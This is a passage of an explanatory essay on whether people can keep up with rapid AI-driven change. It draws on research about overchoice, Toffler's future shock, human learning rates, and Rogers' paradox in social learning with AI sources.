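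The effect looks much weaker on the web as a whole. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled new websites for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. The AI-written or AI-assisted sites were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than the rest were. Both groups scored low, at 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where 1 means identical, so two AI pages picked at random still had almost nothing in common. Months with more AI text also had more similar pages overall, but AI text was increasing throughout, so any other change to the web in those years could have produced the same pattern.

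Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of variety in writing style, although 83 per cent of the Americans they surveyed leaned towards thinking there was one. Respondents may have been noticing particular words. Bestvater and colleagues found that long dashes are about twice as frequent on recent web pages as in 2023, and that the use of "delve" and other words that AI models use often has more than doubled. A few such habits can spread while writers still differ in most other ways.

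*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) tested models that rewrote human news articles. The rewritten coverage could be more diverse in meaning, but it lost information from the originals, so that kind of diversity doesn't help someone trying to find out what happened.

AI seems to make output more alike, by a lot when a model has only a short request to work from and by fairly little across the web. Even without this effect, more items wouldn't have to mean more to learn. Suppose a shop lists 1,000 new products a month, ten of which work in an unfamiliar way. If AI helps it list 100,000, of which twenty are unfamiliar, it has a hundred times as many products but only twice as much to explain. More songs don't have to mean more to learn either, since a listener can play any of the 90,000 in the same way.

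This would no longer hold if AI got better at inventing new kinds of things than at varying old ones. A model that writes songs from a prompt mostly recombines what people have already recorded, but a system that runs experiments can find materials or drugs that nobody had thought of. It would also not hold for products that each follow different rules. Ten new kinds of loan may each go wrong in a different way, so they can bring more novelty than a thousand new lamps that all have a switch.

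Products that affect one another are harder still to keep up with. A pharmacist has to check how medicines interact in pairs. Ten medicines can make 45 pairs and a hundred can make 4,950, so ten times as many medicines could mean over a hundred times as many pairs to check. Songs don't interact in this way, which is one reason the figures from music are a poor guide to the effects of many new drugs or financial products.

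### Toffler's "overchoice"

In *Future Shock* (1970), Toffler predicted "overchoice", where people have so many options that the trouble of choosing cancels out the benefit of having a choice. Many critics at the time expected technology to make everything the same, but Toffler thought automated factories would make variety cheap. His prediction was part of a wider theory that people can adapt to only so much change.

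He was right about the variety, but whether it paralyses people is a separate question. The most famous evidence that it does is *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with six. Of the shoppers who passed, 60 per cent stopped at the larger display and 40 per cent at the smaller one. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one.

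On those figures, about 12 per cent of passing shoppers bought jam when the display was small and about 2 per cent when it was large. A gap that large turned out not to be typical. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), by Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments involving 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The results varied a great deal, though, and extra options put people off in some experiments but appealed to them in others.

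In *Choice Overload* (2015), Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain the variation using 99 results from earlier experiments. They found that large selections cause problems when the options are hard to compare, when the decision is difficult (for example, because time is short), when people don't know what they want, and when they have to choose something rather than just browse. The jam experiment met at least one of these conditions by design, because Iyengar and Lepper had left out strawberry and raspberry so that shoppers wouldn't just reach for a flavour they knew.

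This makes overchoice a poor description of choosing among 253 million songs, because listeners mostly know what they like and picking the wrong track does no harm. It better describes choosing a first AI agent to handle a bank account, or a pension in an industry that didn't exist five years ago. People usually cope with large selections by relying on tastes and habits they formed while the options were fairly stable. Rapid change could take that help away even if the number of options stayed the same. None of the experiments tested this directly. They mostly measured whether people bought something and how satisfied they were, so they reveal little about whether people understood what they had chosen.

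### The "semantic apocalypse"

People might cope well with abundance and still lose something by it. In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much better image generator, and within days social media was full of family photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel responded with *Welcome to the Semantic Apocalypse* (2025). When someone repeats a word often enough, it temporarily loses its meaning, an effect psychologists call semantic satiation. Hoel argued that AI does this to a whole culture. In his view, a style that once meant painstaking drawing and a particular way of looking at childhood becomes one more filter, and seeing thousands of copies spoils the original too.

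The blogger Scott Alexander answered in *The Colors of Her Coat* (2025) that people have always got used to marvels once they became cheap. Medieval painters saved their best blue for the Virgin Mary's robe because the pigment came from a costly stone, and now anyone can have that blue on a screen. He thought people could learn to see common things afresh. Hoel's analogy is also incomplete, because semantic satiation wears off within seconds or minutes once the repetition stops. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who saw a lot of imitation Ghibli enjoy the films less.

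A more practical reply is that people don't look at most of what AI produces. They choose by reputation and habit, and they like what they already know. About 7 per cent more new tracks came out each day in 2025 than in 2024. Yet Luminate's year-end report found that in the United States, streams of tracks no more than 18 months old fell by 1.6 per cent in 2025, while total streaming rose by nearly 5 per cent. Even the biggest AI hit of early 2026 was an "Afro Soul" version of "Papaoutai", a 2013 song by the Belgian singer Stromae. Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026) ranks it first worldwide among tracks that AI made or helped to make.

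The same report says that 60 per cent of Generation Z listeners mostly play music from the 1990s or earlier, up from 18 per cent in 2021. That probably overstates the shift. Music from before 2000 got only about 12 per cent of American streams in Luminate's 2025 figures, so some of these young people may have been describing their taste more than their listening. Old television is more clearly popular. Library titles get nearly four times the viewing hours of the streaming services' originals, but there are nearly three times as many library titles, so the difference per title is modest.

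Some people are turning against AI music as they hear more about it. Luminate's surveys found that interest fell between May and November 2025, although about a third of people were indifferent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

But reputation only works as a filter if people know who made something, and with music they often don't. In a survey that Deezer (2026) commissioned in eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57 per cent had at least one such track. These were different groups of people, and one track among hundreds is easy to miss, but many listeners must still be wrong about what is in their own playlists.

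This may not matter much for a song, but it matters more where people use style to judge something else. An employer could once tell from a careful covering letter that the applicant could write and had taken some trouble, and a well-made website suggested a firm with money and staff. Once AI can produce either in a minute, employers may learn less about applicants from their letters, even if more of the letters are good.

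## How much change one person can keep up with

Even if people ignore most new products, some changes still affect them, and they have limited time to learn. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how they can fall behind.

Suppose a woman has reason to understand N things, such as how her bank handles fraud, what her doctor's tests can detect and which skills local employers want. Every year a fraction δ (delta) of these things change so much that she has to learn them afresh, and she has time to learn L things a year. If she understands U things, then δ × U of them go out of date each year. Her understanding settles where she learns as fast as her knowledge goes out of date:

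U = L/δ, or N if that is smaller

Suppose a person has 1,000 things to understand and can learn 100 a year. If 5 per cent of them change each year, she has 50 to relearn, and she stays up to date with time to spare. At 10 per cent, she can only just keep up. At 20 per cent, she ends up understanding 500 things, and at 50 per cent, only 200.

When the rate of change doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, she loses only her spare time, but when it doubles again to 20 per cent, she loses half of what she understood. So understanding can hold for a long time and then fall quickly, and coping with one doubling is poor evidence that people will cope with the next. The fall could take only a few years. If a century of change happened in a decade, and the rate rose at once from 5 to 50 per cent, she would understand 600 things after one year, 400 after two and 300 after three. People would fall behind at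 different times. Someone with two jobs who can learn only 40 things a year is already behind at 5 per cent.

The model leaves out several things that make it easier to keep up. General principles carry over, so someone who understands compound interest has less to learn about a new kind of loan. Many of the 1,000 things may not be worth learning, and for others she can copy her neighbours. Designers can also make a new product simpler than the one it replaces. She may also need few facts to stay oriented. If a few dozen are enough to know roughly who governs, how people earn a living and what a pension will buy, she could relearn them all every year.

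However, the model is too optimistic because it leaves out the fact that people understand new things partly by comparing them with what they already know. As her knowledge goes out of date, she may learn more slowly, which would make the fall steeper.

### Ten bits a second

Nobody knows the value of L for a real person, but there are estimates of how fast people take in and use information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts it at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. For example, a very fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

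Tasks that don't depend on fast fingers give similar results. One champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied it for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in roughly 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in 17.7 bits a second. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits a second. All of these rates are tiny compared with the 1.6 billion bits a second that the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit.

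The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement (reported in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*). Sauerbrei told the New York Times that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip (Zimmer, 2024). But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and people learn about pensions and elections consciously. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated an even lower rate of 3 to 4 bits a second for cognitive control, the process by which people select what to think about.

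Another objection is that all these people were using their own bodies and a fixed set of tools. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) makes this point about brain implants, but also raises the possibility that people would still be slow to work out what to do next.

Ten bits a second is slow, but it probably isn't what stops people from keeping up. It amounts to about two words of English a second, so reading for an hour a day at that speed would cover 2.6 million words a year, or 26 long books. Most people need far less than that to understand how their bank has changed. No one has ever kept up by reading everything. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) takes 7,280 books as a reasonable limit for a lifetime, assuming two a week for 70 years. In 1965, Toffler already put the number of significant academic papers at perhaps a million a year.

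Time is a more serious limit. Someone who now spends twenty minutes a day keeping up would need three hours and twenty minutes if everything changed ten times as fast. Better explanations could reduce that time by leaving out what they don't need, but more information wouldn't help.

### Age and learning

Children have a great deal to learn and mostly succeed. In a study that Xie and Alanwar cite, Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated that a 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words, not counting different forms of the same word, or nearly six new words for every day since birth. They estimated that people learn only about 6,000 more between the ages of 20 and 60, or roughly one every two days.

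This doesn't mean that adults learn at a tenth of the speed, since they already know most of the words they meet and have less to learn. Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine's *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (2015) compared the test scores of people of different ages, including tens of thousands who took tests online. Speed at simple mental tasks peaked in the late teens, but vocabulary was still rising late in middle age. People of different ages grew up in different times, so some of these differences may not be due to ageing.

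Older people seem to make up for slower learning by knowing more. A nurse of 60 may need longer than a younger colleague to learn an unfamiliar computer system, but she can quickly see what a new drug is for because she has known twenty others like it. That advantage depends on new things resembling old ones. If hospitals adopted treatments that worked on unfamiliar principles, her knowledge would help her much less, and she would still be slower to learn.

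### The illusion of explanatory depth

People who fall behind may not notice. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. Participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they tried to answer a question testing their understanding of the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the "illusion of explanatory depth".

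People were much less overconfident about facts such as capital cities than about how devices work, and they weren't overconfident about film plots or procedures such as how to bake biscuits. They seem to judge their practical understanding fairly well but their causal understanding badly. One likely reason is that people often follow recipes but rarely have to explain how a device such as a toilet works. Another is that they mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together. Overconfidence was greatest for devices with the most visible parts relative to hidden ones.

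By that reasoning, people might be less overconfident about an AI agent, since nearly all of it is hidden. But an agent can also explain itself fluently whenever asked, and a person could easily mistake having an explanation for understanding the agent.

The experiments also suggest that slow change didn't ensure understanding in the past. Rozenblit and Keil's participants, who included Yale students, couldn't properly explain technology that was decades or centuries old. They'd had plenty of time to learn how a lock works, but most had never needed to. So a future in which people can't explain their household machines would be much like the present. The illusion of understanding does more harm when people have to judge whether they are still up to date, because asking them how well they understand their bank or government won't reveal how much they no longer understand.

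### Future shock

In the model, rapid change doesn't affect people's ability to learn, but Toffler thought it would damage that ability. He argued that people have an "adaptive range" and cope badly with either too little novelty or too much. Future shock happens when change pushes someone above that range. He compared it to the culture shock of a traveller in a country where "yes" may mean "no", except that people with future shock have no familiar society to return to.

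In *Future Shock*, Toffler argued, partly from biology, that a person can handle only so much change. When something unexpected happens, a person's pupils widen, muscles tense and heart rate changes, a reaction psychologists call the orientation response. If the pressure continues, the body releases stress hormones. Toffler believed that each reaction wears the body down a little, so as a society speeds up, more of its members will become ill and make worse decisions.

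His main evidence came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe. In 1967 they published a scale of 43 life events, scored by how much readjustment people thought each required. The death of a spouse counted for 100 points, divorce for 73, marriage for 50, moving house for 20 and Christmas for 12. People add up the points for the events they have experienced in a given period, and a high total is supposed to predict illness. Rahe tested this on about 2,500 American sailors, and those with higher totals before a voyage did report more illness at sea. But the correlation was only 0.118, so the points accounted for between 1 and 2 per cent of the differences in illness.

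The scale also mixes change with misfortune. Toffler cites a British study of 4,486 widowers, whose death rate rose by about 40 per cent in the first six months after they lost their wives. He suggests the cause may be the many changes a widower has to make, rather than grief. The study can't separate the two, but in 1975 Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer found that distress was associated with unwelcome life events and mostly not with welcome ones. If mainly bad changes harm people, the pace of change matters less than Toffler thought, and a decade of rapid but welcome inventions might do little damage.

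Other evidence in the book has a similar weakness. Toffler describes a British soldier in Burma who fell asleep under machine-gun fire, and doctors who saw the same apathy in other exhausted troops. These men were surrounded by novelty, but they were also in danger of being killed. In a Swedish experiment, office workers' stress hormones rose both when they watched a frightening film and when they laughed at a comedy, so the rise alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. Toffler admitted there was less direct evidence about too much stimulation than about too little. None of these studies measured how people responded to new technology.

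### What happened after 1970

Toffler expected millions of people to suffer from future shock before the end of the twentieth century, and he thought the "malaise, mass neurosis, irrationality" of his own time were early signs. Nineteenth-century doctors had already made a similar claim, blaming modern life for nervous exhaustion.

However, change didn't speed up as Toffler expected. The futurist Andrew Curry, in Resilience's *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), points out that Toffler took growth rates of 5 to 10 per cent a year as a sign of things to come, just as the post-war boom was ending. Economic growth, productivity growth and population growth all slowed in the following decades, and airliners stopped getting faster. Curry also cites the economist Robert Gordon, who argues that early twentieth-century inventions, such as the car and the washing machine, changed life more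 than computers did later. Since the predicted acceleration didn't happen, the missing epidemic is only weak evidence against Toffler's theory, and even weaker evidence about how people would cope with a century of change in a decade.

The music historian Ted Gioia argues in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* that Toffler got the effect backwards and that technology has made people numb. He says companies simplified everything until people could manage it by swiping left or right, and their algorithms now show people almost the same things every day. Film studios keep releasing sequels, with Harrison Ford still in the lead at 80. Gioia agrees that more people are anxious, depressed or addicted, but he blames a lack of change in the culture.

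Gioia offers impressions and examples rather than measurements, but he is right about the simplification, which is one of the things the model omits. People can learn to use many new devices if each takes only a minute. But this gives them only practical understanding, and someone who swipes through a feed all day may know nothing about who decides what is in it.

One of Gioia's readers replied that we should expect people in shock to be numb, as they are after a car accident. Toffler could have said the same, since British researchers had described apathy as the last stage of collapse in the soldiers he discussed. But if panic and indifference both count as future shock, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

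### Misfiring instincts and manufactured normality

Some of what people rely on isn't learned in the ordinary sense, so they can't simply learn a new version. In *crash space*, the Canadian novelist R. Scott Bakker (2017) argues that people understand one another through quick rules of thumb that evolved because they worked in the surroundings our ancestors lived in. People can tell that a friend is angry without knowing how a brain works, because a raised voice and a frown are reliable cues. When the surroundings change so that such cues are no longer reliable, people end up in what he calls "crash space", where instincts that seem to fit the problem lead them to the wrong answer.

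Zheng and Meister suggest that humans can manage on 10 bits of information a second because their ancestors lived where the world was slow enough. They compare what can go wrong in a faster world to a snail crossing a motorway.

Chatbots are an obvious candidate for crash space. In the past, anyone who answered people with warmth and apparent insight was always another person, with a memory, interests and a reputation to lose. A chatbot can give the same cues without some or all of these. Bakker himself worries most about people altering their own brains, because that affects how they deal with every situation at once. For example, he says the power to erase painful memories looks harmless but might turn out to be disastrous.

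Bakker's argument is philosophical, and he doesn't measure how often instincts misfire. People have also corrected for misleading cues before. Most adults know that an actor who cries on screen isn't in pain, though they may cry too. In comments on the blog that carried his text, Bakker predicted that every aid people build to help them cope would probably make their instincts even less reliable. Another writer mostly agreed, but thought people could use AI guidance to design surroundings they could cope with better. Bakker's prediction seems too sweeping, since glasses and maps haven't made people unable to find their way home. But people need time to learn a correction and pass it on, and they may not have enough if the misleading cues keep changing.

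In *Welcome to the Future Nauseous* (2012), the writer Venkatesh Rao gives a reason why people may not feel that anything has changed. He argues that they live in a "manufactured normalcy field", in which designers, companies and habit make new technology feel familiar. Airline passengers travel at several hundred miles an hour, for example, but the airline makes the flight feel like sitting in a slightly cramped room. According to Rao, people adopt a technology when someone manages to present it this way, and those who suddenly see past the presentation feel "future nausea".

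This would explain how technology could change so much after 1970 without the mass disorientation that Toffler expected. It also suggests that people's calm is weak evidence of their understanding, since passengers feel at home on an aeroplane whether or not they know how it flies. Making things feel normal can even lead people into crash space. For example, an AI agent that talks like a helpful assistant is easy to use because its social cues are familiar, but the same cues can lead users to assume that it has a human assistant's loyalties.

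### How people experience the pace of AI

Two papers from 2026 deal more directly with how people experience AI's rapid progress. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part both times. Interviewees often said that it was hard to keep up, and they said so more in the second round, after ChatGPT came out. Diana, a manager, said that a person's skills become "antiquated overnight" and that the new systems scared her. Marco, who worked on AI policy, joked that he had trouble "thinking beyond the weekend".

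But some participants felt they could keep up with their own part of the field, though they found it much harder to follow several parts at once. In the model's terms, they coped by reducing N. Younger and more junior people also noticed the fast pace but were typically more excited than worried. This may have more to do with position than age, since many senior people had to supervise methods they had never used themselves.

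In the interviews, participants described what they found difficult. The interviews don't show how many others feel the same, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone who felt left behind understood less. The researchers found participants through the attendance lists of AI events on LinkedIn, so the participants probably had more experience with AI and more interest in it than most people. The interviews also ended in 2023, well before agents that can write software or shop for their users.

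*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026), by two psychiatrists and a computer scientist, proposes the name "philosophical vertigo" for a condition with three parts. People lose their sense of what kinds of beings exist, they no longer agree on whom or what to believe, and everything starts to feel urgent and full of meaning. This could happen through long conversations with a chatbot, or just through hearing about AI from advertisements, news and friends.

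If they are right, the model misses the most serious kind of change. A woman who has to relearn how her bank works still knows what a bank is and what would count as evidence of fraud. Someone who is no longer sure what counts as a person, or as evidence, would get little use from the few dozen facts needed for orientation, because she wouldn't know how to interpret them. Pollak and colleagues also doubt that teaching people how the technology works would solve this, because people respond socially to computers even when they know they are dealing with machines.

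Their paper proposes a concept and doesn't measure how common the condition is. They treat cases in which chatbots have encouraged delusions as the visible extreme of something much more widespread. They may be right, but a few severe cases can't show that milder ones are common. They also offer a hypothesis for others to test, that younger people attribute feelings to AI more readily, while older people who come to do so find the change more unsettling. Shanahan works for Google's parent company and owns shares in it, and the other two have had research funding from OpenAI. AI companies could gain from seeming to make powerful machines but not from seeming to make their users ill, so these ties don't obviously favour the paper's conclusion.

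The idea also has the same weakness as Toffler's. Pollak and colleagues say that people with philosophical vertigo may express either more or less certainty, so neither confidence nor doubt would count against the idea. Researchers could test it by asking the same people every year what they think a mind is and which sources they trust, then checking whether their answers change more often as AI advances.

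## How knowledge spreads when the world keeps changing

Someone who has time to learn only 100 things a year doesn't have to work them all out alone. She can ask a colleague how the new payroll system works, or open an account at the bank her sister uses. Researchers call learning by copying or being told "social learning". People do so much of it because it takes less time and carries less risk than trial and error. *Model 18*, an online tutorial, points out that eating the kind of wild mushroom a healthy neighbour eats is safer than trying whatever grows in the woods.

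But copied knowledge may be out of date. The sister chose her bank three years ago, and it may have raised its fees since. If she was following a friend's advice, the information is even older.

### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers asked whether the ability to copy others makes a population better off. He imagined an animal, the "snerdwump", that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn for themselves how to behave, and the rest copy a random member of the previous generation. He found that copying spreads but leaves the population no better off on average, and a simplified version of his model shows why.

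Suppose that behaving correctly has a benefit of 1 and behaving wrongly has none. Finding out for oneself always works but reduces the benefit to 1 − c. Copying doesn't reduce the benefit, but it fails if the person copied was wrong or if the world has changed since. The world changes with probability u in each period.

Let h be the share of people who find out for themselves, and q the chance that a copier is right. A copier picks someone at random from the previous period. With probability h that person had found out and was right, and otherwise that person was another copier, who was right with probability q. Once things settle down,

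q = (1 − u) × [h + (1 − h) × q]

People switch to whichever method pays better. While copiers are rare, copying pays well, because most of the people they copy have just found out the answer. As copying spreads, more of the answers come from other copiers and are older. People stop switching when the two methods pay the same, so that q = 1 − c. Putting this into the equation and solving for h gives

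h = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

If finding out costs a fifth of what the right answer is worth (c = 0.2), the results are:

| Chance of change per period (u) | Share who find out for themselves | Share of everyone who is right | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 81% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 21% | 84% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 44% | 89% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 0.8 |

Copying disappears once u reaches c. The average payoff is 0.8 throughout, the same as if nobody could copy. This is Rogers' paradox. Copying saves effort, but people keep switching to it until outdated answers cancel out the saving.

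### When finding out gets harder

In this model, faster change makes people right more often because it drives them to learn for themselves. Rogers thought this might explain why Aché foragers in Paraguay chose their food so well. The available food may have changed too quickly for tradition to help much, so they had to judge for themselves. He expected hunting techniques, which go out of date slowly and are hard to learn alone, to fit the foragers' circumstances less closely.

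Faster change therefore first increases the effort people put into staying informed. At a 1 per cent rate of change, the average effort people put into this equals less than 1 per cent of the value of a right answer, and at 10 per cent it equals nearly 9 per cent. Understanding falls only if finding out also gets harder. If the effort of finding out (c) doubled to 0.4 while the rate of change (u) stayed at 10 per cent, the share of people who were right would drop from 89 to 67 per cent.

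Finding out could also get harder because people run out of time. If h is read as the share of questions each person looks into, that share can rise from 4 to 44 per cent in the model whenever that is worthwhile. Real people have the limits on learning described earlier. Suppose they could never look into more than 4 per cent of questions. At a 1 per cent rate of change, copying would spread those few answers well enough that people were still right about 81 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, they would be right only about 29 per cent of the time, and they wouldn't have time to find out more even though they would benefit from it.

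### Memory and unfamiliar choices

Rogers' snerdwumps know only one way to behave at a time. In *Social learning and memory*, Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler (2023) simulated 200 individuals who could remember many ways to behave. Their world switched between two states, such as wet and dry, and they gradually forgot what they rarely used. Copying stayed useful however often the world changed. When it changed in 5 per cent of periods, about 128 of the 200 already knew, just before each switch, a good way to behave in the next state. Forgetting also helped, because individuals who never forgot kept acting on bad ideas they had picked up.

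Ammar and colleagues point out that this works only if the same or similar conditions come back. Some do. For example, people who lived through high inflation in the 1970s had something useful to pass on when it returned in the 2020s. But nobody has past experience with the first AI agent that could empty a bank account, although people who remember older frauds may recognise part of what is going on.

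New technology also gives people more options, which can make copying more useful. In Turner, Moya and colleagues' *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* (2023), simulated individuals all learned by trial and error, but some began with the estimates of a successful member of the previous generation. Faster change made this head start less useful, while more options made it more useful. With enough options, copying could prevail even when the best choice was more likely than not to change between generations, because someone starting from nothing had little chance of finding it. Copying also helped when there was time for only a few trials.

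A technology explosion could bring faster change, which discourages copying, but also more options and less time to try each one, which encourage it. People might well go on copying even if much of what they copied was wrong. They would do best to treat what they copy as a starting point. In Turner and colleagues' simulation, copiers counted everything they had learned from their teacher about an option as a single trial, so their own experience could soon outweigh it.

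### The declining value of elders' knowledge

Rapid change also affects whom it makes sense to copy. The anthropologist Margaret Mead suggested that older people have authority in slowly changing societies because the young will face much the same world, and that they lose it when the world changes faster. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* (Deffner and McElreath, 2022) expresses this idea mathematically by adding age to Rogers' model.

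Two things happen to people's knowledge as they age. The world changes and makes some of it wrong. But if mistakes are dangerous, fewer of the people who make them reach old age, so those who do are more likely to be people who got it right. In a slowly growing population, older people are right more often than younger ones if

p < 1 − u / (1 − σ)

Here p is the chance that a young person learns the right behaviour, and σ (sigma) is the chance that someone who behaves wrongly survives each period, divided by the chance for someone who behaves correctly. Suppose σ is 0.9. If the world changes in 1 per cent of periods, older people are more likely than the young to know the right behaviour as long as p is below 0.9. If it changes in 5 per cent of periods, p must be below 0.5, and at 10 per cent older people are never more likely to know it.

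Few mistakes about new technology are fatal. Someone who misunderstands a payment app may lose money but will probably live just as long. If σ is 0.99, a 1 per cent rate of change is enough to remove the advantage of age. In Deffner and McElreath's simulations, selection also favoured copying the young when change was frequent. A strong preference for copying the old evolved mainly when copying often failed.

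Their model leaves out skills that take decades to master, and they acknowledge that these skills could make older people better teachers for a different reason. Older people may also be better at helping others make sense of events than at giving practical advice, because how governments behave in a crisis probably changes more slowly than software does. But if young people stop asking their elders how to use things, they may also hear less from them about other subjects.

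Adding age to the model doesn't remove Rogers' paradox, and it shows another way rapid change can do harm. In the original model, a whole generation is replaced before the world changes again. If people live through such changes but learn only when young, even those who found things out for themselves end up out of date, and the average payoff falls as change speeds up. Adults can reduce this loss by continuing to learn.

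People seem able to work out whom to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,941 participants. In one, people chose between coloured squares that sometimes gave a reward, and saw which squares others had picked. The majority was a good guide for one group and a bad guide for the other. When both groups then faced two new squares, 92 per cent of the first group followed the majority on their first choice, compared with 30 per cent of the second.

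This is encouraging, since people who can learn to distrust a misleading source could also learn to distrust an outdated one. However, the participants found out after every choice whether it had been a good one. Someone who copies a friend's pension plan may wait thirty years to find out, and by then the friend's other advice will also be out of date.

### An AI that learns from everyone

Copying one neighbour can be risky. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) uses a simulated population of 1,000 to test whether an AI that has learned from everybody is a much better source. People who tried to find out alone took a small penalty and succeeded about two thirds of the time, while asking the AI carried no penalty. After every period the AI updated to match the whole population, so it was right exactly as often as the average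 person.

Collective understanding here means the share of people whose behaviour suited the current state of the world. It was 0.58 both without any copying and with the AI. Making the AI easier to learn from or more reliable than another person didn't change this in the long run, because people responded by finding out less for themselves, and the AI then had less to learn from.

Collins and colleagues tried several remedies. Making the AI unavailable whenever people could expect to do better by learning on their own greatly reduced their reliance on it but didn't improve collective understanding. Understanding did improve when people asked the AI first, checked whether its answer worked, and learned on their own if it didn't. This gain was smaller when the world changed in half of all periods. Updating the AI more often helped only up to a point, but updating it too rarely did harm, especially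 in a fast-changing world.

Checking an answer after using it helps because it brings in new information, while deciding beforehand which source to use only moves people from one source to another. But the simulated people can always tell whether an answer worked, and real people sometimes can't. A driver soon finds out that a route was wrong, but a patient who gets better may never know whether the treatment helped.

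A later paper, *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), suggests that choosing in advance can also help if the guidance is good enough. Steering each learner towards the most promising way of learning raised understanding above the level in Rogers' paradox. The method estimates how good each source is from its past right and wrong answers, so someone has to know the right answers, and past performance may be a poor guide if the world has changed.

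In the most worrying of Collins and colleagues' simulations, using the AI weakened people's own ability to learn. Each time someone learned from it, their chance of finding things out alone fell by a tenth, so after ten uses it was about a third of what it had been. Even though people checked the AI's answers, the population ended up with a poorer understanding than in simulations without this damage. When people could also learn from one another, which took more effort, they gradually moved away from the AI and understanding stayed high. Collins and colleagues assumed the one-tenth drop rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows what could happen if AI has this effect, not whether it does.

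### Who keeps the AI up to date?

Real language models learn from text, some of which comes from earlier models. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) adds this to the theory. In its model, some people write down what they found out themselves, others write down what an AI told them, and the next AI trains on all of it. If that AI copies perfectly, the same formula as before, u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u)), gives the share of its training text that must contain freshly discovered facts. The AI's accuracy settles at 1 − c, so if finding out costs 30 per cent of what the answer is worth, the AI is right 70 per cent of the time.

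More people have to keep finding things out when AI writes some of the text. With that cost and a 5 per cent rate of change, the share is about 12 per cent if people write all the text and about 25 per cent if AI writes half of it. In Le's simulation, people benefit when the AI first arrives, because most of them are still finding things out and the AI has good material to learn from. The gains disappear as more people rely on it. If real AI systems followed this pattern, a few good years would be weak evidence that they keep people well informed.

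But the result that nobody gains depends on everyone facing the same costs. When Le let costs vary from 0 to 0.6, the average payoff rose from 0.70 to 0.84, and the gains went to the people who found learning hardest. The average payoff was higher still, at 0.93, when checking an answer cost 0.05 and finding out cost 0.3, and people had no reason to stop checking.

Le also trained small language models on facts about 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. Each new model continued from the previous one, with 30 per cent of its training text fresh and the rest written by its predecessor. The later models named the right city for 65 per cent of people when nobody moved. When 40 per cent of people moved between one model and the next, that share fell to 28 per cent, and for 21 per cent of people the models named a city where the person used to live.

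The results were different when the training text was about new subjects. Le trained models on summaries of research papers from 2023 to 2026, and moving on to newer papers each time did little extra damage. New research mostly added knowledge and rarely made the old text false. Likewise, what people know about old lamps stays true when a new kind is invented, but good advice can become bad when a bank changes its fraud rules. The number of inventions is therefore a poor measure of how fast copied knowledge goes out of date.

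Two other theoretical papers reach related conclusions. According to *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), small errors can grow when an AI retrains on conversations it has already influenced, even if nobody intends harm. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) finds that local, specialised systems improve learning more reliably than a single central one. None of this work has tested whether real populations of AI users behave as the equations predict.

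### AI that finds things out for itself

The main weakness of these models for judging the effects of current AI is that their AI mostly just copies. An AI that runs experiments can learn things that nobody has written down. In Rogers' terms, it learns for itself, and everyone can then copy it straight away. If learning alone yields a benefit of 0.8 and the AI's investigations are right 95 per cent of the time, everyone can get 0.95 by asking it, with nothing deducted for asking, so the paradox disappears.

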